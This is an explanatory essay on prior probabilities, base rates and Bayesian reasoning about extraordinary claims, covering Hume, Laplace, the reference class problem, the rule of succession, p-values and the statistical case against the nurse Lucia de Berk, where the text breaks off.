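# Priors and Base Rates in Judging Extraordinary Claims, and Whether a Prior Is a Heuristic

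## What priors, base rates and heuristics are

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Priors matter because the same evidence can be enough for one claim and nowhere near enough for another. The NESS's *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015), a post on a skeptics' website, gives an everyday example. A driver comes home, says that they hit a deer, and points to a large dent in the fender with some blood and brown hair on it. Most spouses would believe this, and so would the insurance company. If the driver instead pointed to the same dent and hair and said that they had hit Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature of North American legend, most spouses would want more evidence.

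The fender is the same in both stories, but the two collisions were not equally probable before anyone looked at the fender. Deer often wander onto roads, and nobody has yet produced a Bigfoot specimen. The hair doesn't help to decide between the two animals, since either would leave some.

### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

Probability here means a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how confident someone is in a claim. It applies to single events as well as repeated ones, so we can ask how probable it is that the driver hit a deer last night. The posterior is the probability of the claim after taking the evidence into account.

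Bayes' theorem, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century English mathematician Thomas Bayes, connects the two. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts it in words: take the prior, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and scale the result by how common that evidence is across the board. With H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and the upright bar for "given":

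P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence. Fortunately it drops out. Write the same equation for "not H", divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The fraction on the left is therefore the posterior odds, and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. So the rule is short enough to remember:

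**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Weinberg's *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* gives a simple numerical example. Homer is often late for work. In his imaginary world, lateness has only two possible causes. Heavy traffic causes 98% of his late arrivals, and alien abduction causes the other 2%. Homer is fairly honest and names the true cause 95% of the time. On Friday he arrives late and says that aliens abducted him, and his manager has to decide whether to believe him.

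The prior odds on aliens are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If aliens did take him, the probability that he says so is 95%. If traffic held him up, the probability that he blames aliens is 5%. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, which is 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 19 to 49. The posterior probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 19/68, or about 28%.

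The same answer comes from counting cases. Here are 1,000 of Homer's late arrivals, with Weinberg's figures:

| True cause | Homer says "traffic" | Homer says "aliens" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Aliens | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| All late arrivals | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

Homer blames aliens 68 times and is right 19 times. Many people find this surprising, because he tells the truth 950 times in 1,000. But traffic causes so many of his delays that, even though he rarely lies about them, his 49 false reports of abduction outnumber the 19 true ones. When he blames traffic, he is right 931 times out of 932.

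Weinberg admits how artificial this model is. It has only two causes, their frequencies are known exactly, and Homer is equally reliable about both. Real claims rarely meet any of these conditions. Bayes' rule still holds, but people can disagree about every number that goes into it.

### Where base rates and heuristics come in

A base rate is how often something is true among cases of a given kind, and those cases are the reference class. Here the reference class is Homer's late arrivals, and the base rate of abduction is 2%.

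A base rate is a fact about a set of cases, while a prior is somebody's degree of belief about a particular claim. The two are easy to confuse here because the manager used the 2% base rate as her prior. If she had heard on the radio that every road into town was clear on Friday morning, the base rate would still have been 2%, but she would have been foolish to keep using it as her prior for that day.

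Some priors have no obvious base rate behind them. The makers of Orbo, a small cube, said it could recharge USB devices with free energy. They let people draw power from the cube but not open it. The claim conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics, so people can doubt it without knowing how many similar devices have failed. As The NESS points out, a company that claimed a small improvement in the lithium-ion battery would not face the same demand for evidence.

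"Prior" is a relative term, and one should always ask: prior to what? Once Homer has given his excuse, 28% is the manager's posterior. Now a colleague, exactly as reliable as Homer, says that she saw the abduction with her own eyes. For the purpose of weighing her report, 28% is the prior. The odds go from 19 to 49 up to 361 to 49, or about 88%. (This works only if her report is independent of his. If she is just repeating what Homer told her in the car park, the manager has learned almost nothing new.)

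The posterior from one update becomes the prior for the next, so a prior usually reflects a good deal of earlier evidence. The prior against a free-energy cube, for example, summarises a long record of experiments on heat and work. That is why The NESS describes prior probability as a reflection of what existing evidence already supports, and why it thinks that ignoring priors amounts to favouring the newest result merely because it is the newest. This seems right but incomplete, because Bayes' rule can be applied to any prior, whether it is based on two centuries of physics or made up.

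A heuristic is a simple procedure for judging or deciding that ignores part of the available information. For example, Homer's manager might adopt the rule of always assuming that traffic was the cause, whatever Homer says. This rule is right 980 times in 1,000 on Weinberg's figures, compared with 950 for always believing Homer. It also takes less effort than listening to him.

The manager's rule also errs in only one direction, by recording all 20 genuine abductions as traffic. A bias is a systematic error in judgement, and the rule shows how a heuristic can be useful overall and still produce one. With Homer's word alone, the full calculation gives the same verdict as the rule, because a 28% probability of abduction is well below half. After the colleague's report, the calculation favours aliens, but the rule still gives traffic as the answer.

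### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan made famous the best-known maxim saying that improbable claims need stronger support, and many people credit it to him. But *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* (O'Toole, 2021) lists dated variants starting in 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof".

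Many early users of the maxim were arguing about religion, and not all of them were doubters. Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) describes an 1824 author who used the maxim against Quaker prophetesses because they could work no miracles, and an 1895 author who said Christ had met the standard. A 1911 book in favour of spirit photography stated the maxim in nearly its modern words and then presented what its author considered the required evidence. These writers all accepted the principle but disagreed about who had satisfied it.

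The philosopher David Hume treated belief as a matter of degree in *Of Miracles* (1748). He wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and that testimony loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". His test for miracles goes further than the maxim by comparing how likely the event is with how likely it is that the witness is lying or mistaken.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace came closer to the modern form. In the standard English translation, he concludes that an event needs "strong proofs" in proportion to how extraordinary it is. O'Toole (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found the French sentence in a yearbook printed in 1811 and again in Laplace's 1814 essay on probabilities. Pinker attributes a different line to Laplace, in which the weight of evidence for a claim must be "proportioned to its strangeness".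 In the sentence O'Toole transcribed, Laplace does not mention strangeness. He writes that the less likely an event is, the more likely it is that the witnesses have deceived someone or been deceived themselves.

The modern wording dates from the 1970s. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who would soon edit the magazine now called *Skeptical Inquirer*, wrote in a letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof." He compared a witness who saw two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who saw two men floating in the air. Truzzi said he was condensing Hume and Laplace, in an account reproduced by Mullins (2015) in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*. Mullins also found Sagan using "evidence" in place of "proof" in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. Sagan repeated that version in his book *Broca's Brain*, published in 1979. Skepticblog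 wrongly dates the book to 1974, which would put Sagan ahead of Truzzi.

### Four senses of "extraordinary"

Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and people have used the word to describe claims in at least four senses: improbable, strange, contrary to what most experts think, and large in their consequences. Only improbability enters Bayes' rule as a prior. Weinberg similarly argues that a claim can be novel, useful or complex without needing stronger evidence. From here on, "extraordinary claim" means a claim with a very low prior.

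People easily mistake strangeness for improbability. In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi complained that many scientists ranked paranormal claims by how odd they felt. The Loch Ness Monster strikes most people as more bizarre than telepathy, but Truzzi argued that an unknown large animal would only modestly surprise zoologists, whereas telepathy would require major changes to psychology, and precognition would require major changes to physics. Later writers used the term "absurdity heuristic" for judging a claim improbable because it does not resemble what one is used to.

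Truzzi's remedy was to measure extraordinariness against existing scientific theory. This improves on gut feeling, but a claim can fit accepted theory and still have a low prior for other reasons. Bigfoot is only mildly extraordinary on his scale, since one more species of ape would overturn very little of that theory. The spouse looking at the dented fender is still right to hesitate, because a population of large apes in North America should have left some bodies behind.

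Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, objects that people use the maxim to silence anyone outside the mainstream. His main example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and set off a period of cooling. Its proponents had physical evidence, including iridium and glass spherules in sediments of the right age, but critics still classed it as an extraordinary claim. Deming's objection has merit, because whether such an impact had a low prior depends on things like how often large objects hit the Earth, and geologists' opinions of the hypothesis are at best indirect evidence about that.

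Deming's own definition is harder to accept. He holds that a claim is extraordinary only if a massive number of observations contradict it, and that those observations must match the claimed case exactly. If a single parameter of an experiment has changed, earlier failures no longer count against the claim. Nobody had tested that particular Orbo cube before, so by this standard the claim to have built a free-energy machine would be ordinary. Deming credits the definition to Hume, but he seems to have misread Hume, who discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Frost was outside the prince's experience but not contrary to it. Hume calls such an event "extraordinary" and says that it needs "pretty strong testimony". He reserves the stricter description, contrary to uniform experience, for miracles.

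A claim's consequences are also separate from its probability. Sagan blurred the two when he told a reporter in 1994, on the subject of alien abductions, that the maxim applied "on issues of this importance". Importance can raise or lower how sure someone needs to be before acting. A faint smell of smoke is enough reason to empty a theatre but not to convict someone of arson, even though the probability of a fire is the same in both cases.

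### Two disputed questions

People disagree about whether a prior is itself a kind of heuristic or something people use heuristics to arrive at. The manager's rule of always blaming traffic is plainly a heuristic, because following it means ignoring Homer's testimony. Her prior of 2% looks different, because she combined it with his testimony to reach her belief. But people seldom calculate, and someone who dismisses a Bigfoot report without looking at the car may well describe this as having a low prior.

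The other dispute is about whether giving extraordinary claims a low prior is principled or biased. In 2022 Pinker defended calling extrasensory perception "paranormal woo-woo" by arguing that everything known about physics counts against it in advance, as does the fact that casinos stay in business. The physicist Brian Josephson replied that scientists keep revising what they thought they understood. Without real grounds for the low prior, he said, the Bayesian method amounts to little more than "I don't believe it, therefore it is not true." A reader of The NESS had raised a similar worry, that a skeptic could look at the evidence first and then set the prior just low enough to dismiss it.

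Truzzi thought that we should be agnostic about unproved claims. Pigliucci replies in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* that suspending judgement is appropriate when nothing favours either answer, as with whether the number of stars visible from Rome tonight is even, but that reports of telepathy are not such a case. Whether he is right depends on where the low prior for telepathy comes from.

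## Where a low prior comes from

Pigliucci's reply to Truzzi works only if the low prior for telepathy has some basis. People who defend a low prior usually point to how rarely similar claims have been true, to an unbroken run of experience, to well-tested laws of nature, or to how complicated the claim is. Some count people or centuries instead, as in the later dispute about whether we live at the most influential time in history, and others rely only on a feeling that the claim is absurd. These sources can give very different priors for the same claim.

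### Frequencies and the reference class problem

The simplest source of a low prior is a count of similar cases, which is how Homer's manager got her 2%. Counting works well when somebody has kept honest records and the cases are alike in the ways that matter.

The base rate depends on which cases count as similar, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Take Orbo, the cube that supposedly recharged devices with free energy. It is a consumer gadget, and suppose that 95% of gadgets do roughly what their makers promise. It is also a new energy technology, and suppose that 5% of those ever work. It is also a free-energy machine, and nobody has ever built one that worked. The first two figures are invented, but real ones would leave the same difficulty.

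Choosing the narrowest class available doesn't solve the problem, because a class narrowed far enough contains only this cube, whose success rate is what we want to know. Deming's demand that earlier failures match the new case in every detail has the same flaw. It seems better to choose the class by the features that bear on whether the claim is true. For Orbo, the lack of any power source surely matters more than the USB port. But counting gadgets can't tell us which features matter. We know that from physics, so part of the prior comes from something other than counting.

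Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem frequentists face when they define probability as a frequency. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, and someone has to decide how to divide up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it measures how far the evidence supports a claim, which depends on what we include in the evidence and how we describe it. On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and the same set-up can be described in many ways. Subjectivists, who treat probability as degree of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that they then offer no guidance about what to believe.

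He proposes treating all probability as conditional. The probability that Orbo works given that it is a gadget is a different quantity from the probability that it works given that it is a free-energy machine, so the two don't contradict each other. He concedes that we still have to decide which one to rely on. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor may call a patient's probability of recovery a personal degree of belief, but she still has to decide which facts about the patient it should reflect.

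### Unbroken experience

A count of zero creates a further problem, because taking the 0% for free-energy machines at face value would make us certain that the next one will fail, and just as certain after two failures as after ten thousand. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman attributes a rule of this kind, the "straight rule", to Hume. Under this rule, if every case so far has gone one way, the probability that all cases go that way is 1. A miracle is an exception to uniform experience, so its probability would be 0.

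Laplace's rule of succession is more cautious. If an event has never happened in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial.

One can derive this without calculus by picturing balls rolled at random onto a long table. The first ball is a marker, and the next n balls all stop to its left. A ball stopping to its right represents the event that nobody has seen, and the marker's position fixes the probability of that event. For the next ball to stop to the right of the marker, it must end up furthest right of all n + 2 balls. Every ball is rolled in the same way, so each is equally likely to end up furthest right, and the probability is 1/(n + 2). Already knowing that the marker is ahead of the n balls that followed it doesn't change this, because it tells us only which of those balls is in the lead, not how far along the table the leading ball lies.

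The usual derivation does the same thing with an unknown chance p that the ordinary outcome occurs. Before any trials, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Averaged over those values, the probability of n ordinary outcomes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the run continues:

P(next outcome is ordinary | n ordinary outcomes) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

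With no trials, the rule of succession gives a probability of one half, which is one way to express Truzzi's agnosticism as a number. After 98 trials without the event, the probability is 1 in 100. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, shows that the formula does not require an infinite range of possible chances. The philosopher C. D. Broad derived the same formula in 1918 for drawing balls from an urn with a finite number of black and white balls in unknown proportion, and two Swiss mathematicians had found it in 1799.

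In his sunrise example, Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. People have mocked him for this ever since. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024) point out in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* that the critics tend to leave out his next sentence, in which he says that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

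Richard Price, a minister and friend of Bayes, used the same reasoning against Hume. Price had prepared Bayes's essay for publication after Bayes died and added the worked examples himself, including one in which a die shows the same face a million times in a row. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, found that Price reused exactly these numbers four years later in his reply to Hume on miracles, with tides in place of the die. Price calculated that if the tide has come in a million times without fail, the odds against a failure on any one occasion are about as likely to be above 1.5 million to 1 as below it. At odds of 1.5 million to 1, we should expect about one failure in the next 1.5 million tides.

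Under the rule of succession, after n successes in a row, the probability that the next k trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a million tides, the probability that the next million all arrive is therefore almost exactly one half. A longer run of uniform experience lowers the probability of an exception on the next occasion, but never to zero.

Earman admits that the evidence is mixed on whether Hume took a proof to mean a probability of 1, because Hume also wrote of weighing a stronger proof against a weaker one, which would make little sense if he did. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, a defence of Hume, rejects this reading and places his account of evidence in a non-mathematical tradition that goes back to Roman law. That may be right about Hume, but anyone who wants to put his argument into numbers will have to give a proof a probability below 1.

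The rule goes wrong when its assumptions are false. It assumes that we know nothing about the subject except the run of results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a ten-year-old child, who by this rule has an 11/12 chance of living another year, while an 80-year-old man has a higher chance, 81/82. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and Norton identifies this assumption in Laplace's treatment of the sunrise. But whatever stopped the sun from rising on Tuesday would probably stop it on Wednesday too.

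A stranger defect is that the rule never allows any confidence in a universal law. As k grows without limit in the formula above, the probability that the run continues falls to zero, however long it has already lasted. Wagenmakers and Matzke point out that, according to the rule, we should expect to find an immortal human if we searched for long enough. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes an alternative from the biologist Haldane, who gave the law itself a positive prior.

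Suppose we give a probability of one half to a law that allows no exceptions, and spread the other half evenly over the possible chances of an exception, as Laplace did. The law makes a run of n ordinary cases certain, while Laplace's spread gives it a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the run raises the odds on the law from 1:1 to (n + 1):1. The probability that the next case is an exception is then 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's spread alone. After a million ordinary cases, that is about one in a trillion instead of one in a million. Both calculations use the same experience, so "it has never happened before" doesn't determine a prior by itself.

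Most of this experience is other people's testimony, as Palonen (2016) observes in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*. If a million people all report the ordinary outcome, then exceptions must be rare, but false reports must be rare too. In Palonen's model the two effects roughly cancel, so an exception reported once has a probability of about one half. This result assumes that people are as likely to report a wonder falsely as an ordinary event. Palonen thinks it would be biased to assume otherwise without grounds. Price, though he opposed Hume's argument, had already supplied some when he noted that marvellous stories tempt people to deceive because they attract attention. A million accurate reports of ordinary events are therefore little evidence that a report of a wonder is accurate.

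### Established laws

The rule of succession assigns the same probability to every event that has not occurred in n trials. But some unseen events would surprise us far more than others, and homeopathy illustrates why.

Homeopaths often dilute a substance thirty times in a row, by a factor of 100 each time. Each step leaves about one molecule in a hundred. If the starting sample contains 10²³ molecules, the expected number left after twelve steps is 0.1, and the remaining eighteen steps only add water to water.

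The homeopathic remedy conflicts with a great deal that we already have reason to believe, whereas a herbal tea that nobody has tested is merely unfamiliar. The tea may well do nothing for hay fever, but it contains plant molecules, many of which affect the body. If it worked, pharmacologists would add one more plant to a long list. If the homeopathic remedy worked, they would have to explain how water could carry the effect of a substance that is no longer there, and why nobody notices this when diluting anything else.

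A claim that contradicts a law can be true only if the law fails in that case. This splits the prior in two:

P(claim) = P(law fails here) × P(claim | law fails here)

The first factor is small because the evidence for a basic law comes from everything that depends on it. The evidence against Orbo includes every refrigerator and power station that behaves as thermodynamics predicts, as well as the record of failed free-energy machines. The second factor is easy to forget, but it lowers the prior further. Even if chemists were badly wrong about dilution, most of the ways they could be wrong would not make this particular remedy cure hay fever. If the first factor is 1 in 100,000 and the second is 1 in 10, the prior is 1 in a million.

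Those figures are only illustrative, and nobody has a good way to measure the first one. The medical blog Science-Based Medicine invites readers to reanalyse trials of treatments such as homeopathy with prior odds from 8 to 1 against up to 99,999 to 1 against. It says even these odds are far more generous than established knowledge warrants. The range is wide, but readers can still use it to check whether any odds within it support a trial's conclusion.

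Priors based on laws fail when people overestimate how well tested a law is or misjudge what it rules out. Palonen's example is the discovery of quasicrystals, which Daniel Shechtman and his colleagues reported in 1984. These are solids whose atoms are arranged in an orderly pattern that never exactly repeats. Crystallographers had considered repetition part of what made something a crystal, and many were hostile to the discovery. But their rule was a generalisation from the crystals they had studied. No deeper physics forbade an orderly pattern without repetition, in the way that thermodynamics forbids a perpetual-motion machine.

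Telepathy falls somewhere in between. Physicists know of no force that could carry thoughts between people undetected, which is a good reason for a low prior. That reason is weaker than the one for doubting Orbo, because telepathy doesn't contradict one specific, well-tested equation the way free energy does.

### Simplicity

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations when the evidence doesn't favour a more complicated one. Its Bayesian form gives more complicated hypotheses lower priors.

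Part of the case for giving longer hypotheses lower priors is arithmetic. We can write any hypothesis as a string of symbols, and strings can be any length, so there are infinitely many possible hypotheses. But the probabilities of rival hypotheses, only one of which can be true, cannot add up to more than one. At most ten of them can have a prior of 10% or more, and at most a thousand can have a prior of 0.1% or more. Since there are only finitely many strings of any given length, hypotheses must on the whole become less probable as they get longer. A particular long hypothesis can still be more probable than a particular short one, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how fast the priors have to fall.

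Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, gives a different reason. He argues that complicated things tend to need more coincidences. He imagines a machine in a closed box that makes shapes at random until it happens to produce a regular die with 4, 6, 8, 12 or 20 sides. More has to go right by accident to make a 20-sided die than a 4-sided one, so the 20-sided die should get a lower prior. Bickel's default method takes each die's initial prior, here 20%, divides it by a measure of complexity, which for a fair die is the number of sides, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This raises the prior for the 4-sided die to 37% and lowers the prior for the 20-sided die to about 7%. His argument is convincing where we know that something arose by accident, but it is less clear why the laws of physics should have come about that way.

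In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a rate at which a hypothesis's prior should fall with its length. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that produces the observations, and gave a program of L binary digits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra digit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten digits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.

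But a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a single symbol for "aliens abducted Homer", the abduction would be the simplest explanation of his lateness. Solomonoff's defenders reply that one can always write a program to translate between two general-purpose languages, so switching languages changes a hypothesis's length by at most the length of the translator. With enough data, this fixed difference stops mattering. But a translator only 100 binary digits long can change a prior by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. When evidence is limited, that could determine whether a single claim counts as ordinary or extraordinary.

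Simplicity also has little to do with some of the lowest priors. "Like cures like", the founding principle of homeopathy, is only three words long, but it is improbable because it conflicts with chemistry.

### Why a prior of zero can never move

Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. But twelve independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, would raise a prior of one in a trillion to about even odds.

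Earman's main objection to the straight rule is that it gives a probability of zero to an event that has never been observed, and no later result could change that. Physicists, for example, have observed an enormous number of protons and have never seen one decay. Yet they have spent a good deal of money on experiments to look for decay, which would make no sense if they followed the rule and were certain that protons never decay.

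Price distinguished the improbable from the impossible in 1758, using a die with a million faces. People may call it impossible to throw one particular face, but that face will come up given enough throws, while a face the die doesn't have never will. Statisticians now call it Cromwell's rule to reserve priors of exactly 0 and 1 for matters of pure logic. Science-Based Medicine blurs the distinction when it says that, as a prior approaches zero, no amount of confirming data should convince us. That is true only at zero. Near zero, ordinary clinical trials will not be enough, but stronger evidence could be.

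Zero priors are also easy to adopt by accident. Laplace gave every exceptionless law a prior of zero by spreading his probability evenly over all possible values of an event's chance, which looks like the most open-minded choice. The mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys later tried to fix this, and Jeffreys's solution was to give simple laws a substantial prior.

### Is there one correct prior?

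Suppose someone has heard all this and still gives homeopathy a prior of 90%. Have they made a mistake, or do they just disagree with us?

Subjective Bayesians hold that the rules of probability are the only constraints on a rational person's priors. Objective Bayesians think that there are further constraints, and in the strongest version evidence and logic together fix a single correct prior. (Statisticians also use "objective prior" for any default that comes from a formula instead of from somebody's beliefs. As Bickel's die shows, a default of that kind can still be a bad choice.)

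The subjectivists' best argument is that nobody has found a neutral way to choose a prior. Suppose all you know about a square is that its sides are between 0 and 2 metres long. If every length is equally probable, the probability that the sides are shorter than 1 metre is one half. But you could just as easily assume that every area between 0 and 4 square metres is equally probable. Sides shorter than 1 metre mean an area under 1 square metre, so the probability is then only one quarter. You have no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

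One argument for following the rules of probability is that someone whose degrees of belief break them can be led to accept a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together are certain to lose money. No comparable argument shows that a strange but consistent prior is irrational. Earman sides with the subjectivists largely for this reason, and he expects every attempt to derive a unique prior from rationality to fail.

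Schwarz objects in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* that some consistent priors make everything we have seen and heard about the 2008 American presidential election strong evidence that John McCain won. A person with those priors could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and remain sure that Barack Obama lost. It is very hard to believe that this person's reasoning has no fault, and if it has one, it must lie in the priors.

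Schwarz has more trouble saying what the fault is. If good priors are those that lead to true beliefs, the best priors would give every truth a probability of 1, which confuses being rational with being well informed. He next tries defining good priors as those that would lead to the truth even if the world had turned out differently. But to say which other worlds count, he ends up relying on the priors we already have. He admits this is a peculiar position and says he would be happy to find a better one.

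The election example shows that some consistent priors are unreasonable, but not that only one is reasonable. Schwarz thinks that, within limits, many are, and this seems the most defensible view. It counts against a 90% prior for homeopathy, which someone could hold only by ignoring most of chemistry, and it doesn't imply that anyone can calculate the right prior precisely.

Subjectivists often add that people who start from different priors will come to agree as they share more evidence, as long as none of them starts at zero. With extraordinary claims, this may take a very long time. Suppose one person gives telepathy a prior of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a billion, and both accept an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 in its favor. The first now puts the odds that telepathy is real at about 10 to 1, while the second puts the probability at one in 100,000.

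## How strong the evidence must be

Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, a claim becomes more likely than not only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it. For a claim with prior odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against it, the evidence must be more than a million times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1 in favor, which requires a likelihood ratio of 19 million.

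Independent pieces of evidence can together make an extraordinary claim probable even if each one is weak. Suppose a test comes out positive 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000,000, twelve independent positive results multiply the odds by 3¹², or 531,441, which raises the claim's probability to about 35%. A thirteenth raises it to about 61%, and sixteen raise it to about 98%.

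Because likelihood ratios multiply, someone who starts with a prior of one in a billion instead of one in a million needs only nineteen positive results instead of thirteen. "Extraordinary evidence" can therefore consist of a fairly small number of ordinary results, as long as they are independent.

In this example, each negative result halves the odds, because it is half as probable if the claim is true (40%) as if it is false (80%). Even if the claim were true, the chance of thirteen positives in a row would be only about 0.13%, so anyone who hears of thirteen successes and no failures should wonder whether somebody left the failures out.

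### Why more data may not help

A rival explanation is any way the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false, including luck, faulty equipment and fraud. Suppose that, when the claim is false, error or fraud would produce the observed data once in 1,000 times. The probability of the data if the claim is false is then at least 1 in 1,000. Since the probability of the data if the claim is true can't be more than 1, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, and the data can't raise prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 above 1 to 1,000.

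If r is the probability that error or fraud produces the data, and c is the probability that luck does so otherwise, then

P(data | claim false) = r + (1 − r) × c

With r at 1 in 1,000, and assuming that a true claim would be certain to produce the data, the results are:

| Probability of the data by luck | Likelihood ratio without error or fraud | Actual likelihood ratio | Posterior odds, from 1 to 1,000,000 |
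|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 91 | 1 to 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 to 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 999 | 1 to 1,001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | just under 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

Between the last two rows, a lucky result becomes a million times less probable, but the posterior odds hardly change. More trials make luck a worse explanation, but they don't help rule out a miswired machine. They don't help rule out fraud either, because an experimenter willing to invent a hundred results could also invent ten thousand.

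The ceiling rises if error and fraud become less likely, or if a second laboratory gets the same result and its errors are independent of the first's. Two such laboratories, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in this way, have a joint ceiling of 1,000,000. If both run the same faulty computer program, the ceiling stays close to 1,000.

The chemist George Price made much the same point about telepathy research in 1955. He wrote that a thousand experiments with astronomical odds against chance would not impress him, but "just one good experiment" would. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues quote him in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), their reply to the precognition experiments discussed below. How low the ceiling is in a given case depends on the rival explanations available, which are discussed in a separate section.

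### What a p-value leaves out

Most researchers report a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. So p = 0.05 does not mean there is a 95% probability that the effect is real. Nor does it mean a likelihood ratio of 20, because calculating that ratio also requires the probability of the data if there is an effect. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that an honest player is very unlikely to win a lottery, but we don't conclude that every winner cheated, because it is much less likely still that the winner found out the number in advance.

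The same p-value can be evidence for or against a bias, depending on the size of the bias we test for. If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, p is about 0.05 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Compared with a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 7.5 times as likely to produce this result, but one that lands heads 75% of the time is only one-thirtieth as likely.

Usually nobody knows how large the bias would be, so the hypothesis "the coin is biased" must cover many possible values. The Bayes factor is the average of the likelihood ratios for these values, with more weight given to the values that seemed more plausible beforehand. It multiplies the prior odds just as an ordinary likelihood ratio does.

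In *Sunday Bayes*, Etz does this for the 60 heads, putting equal weight on 21 values from 0% heads to 100% in steps of five. The Bayes factor is 0.87, which very slightly favours a fair coin. Thirteen of the 21 values fit the data so badly that they contribute practically nothing to the average. Someone who expected only a slight bias towards heads might have put equal weight on 55%, 60% and 65% instead. Etz's figures for those three values give a Bayes factor of about 5.5 in favour of a bias, even though the tosses and the p-value are the same.

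A given p-value limits how strong the evidence can be. In 1987 the statisticians James Berger and Mohan Delampady calculated this limit for hypotheses under which positive and negative effects of the same size are equally likely, and large effects are no more likely than small ones. Etz quotes their results as a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5 for p = 0.05 and at most about 8 for p = 0.01. Even a hypothesis that predicted the observed effect exactly, before anyone collected the data, would get a Bayes factor of only about 7 from p = 0.05.

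If each result with p = 0.05 multiplies the odds by 2.5, which is the best case, then overcoming odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against would take sixteen independent results like this and no failures. Suppose an effect, if real, is 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average). In an experiment with 50 people, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is about four times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. With 500 people, it is about ten times as probable if the effect is *not* real, because an experiment that large would nearly always produce a much smaller p-value if the effect were real. A researcher who checks only whether p is below 0.05 would announce a discovery in both cases.

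### The case of Lucia de Berk

Assuming that a crime is probable just because the data are improbable can do serious harm. Lucia de Berk was a Dutch nurse whose colleagues suspected her of killing patients. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2022) describes the figures against her. On one hospital ward, eight "incidents" occurred in 1,029 shifts, all during her shifts. At another hospital, where she had worked earlier, she worked a single shift on one ward, and one of that ward's five incidents happened during it. On another ward there, she worked about a sixth of the shifts, and a third of the 14 incidents happened during them.

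Henk Elffers, a psychologist of law, told the court that the chance of an innocent nurse experiencing so many incidents was 1 in 342 million. Newspapers repeated the number, and it persuaded even journalists who had doubted the case.

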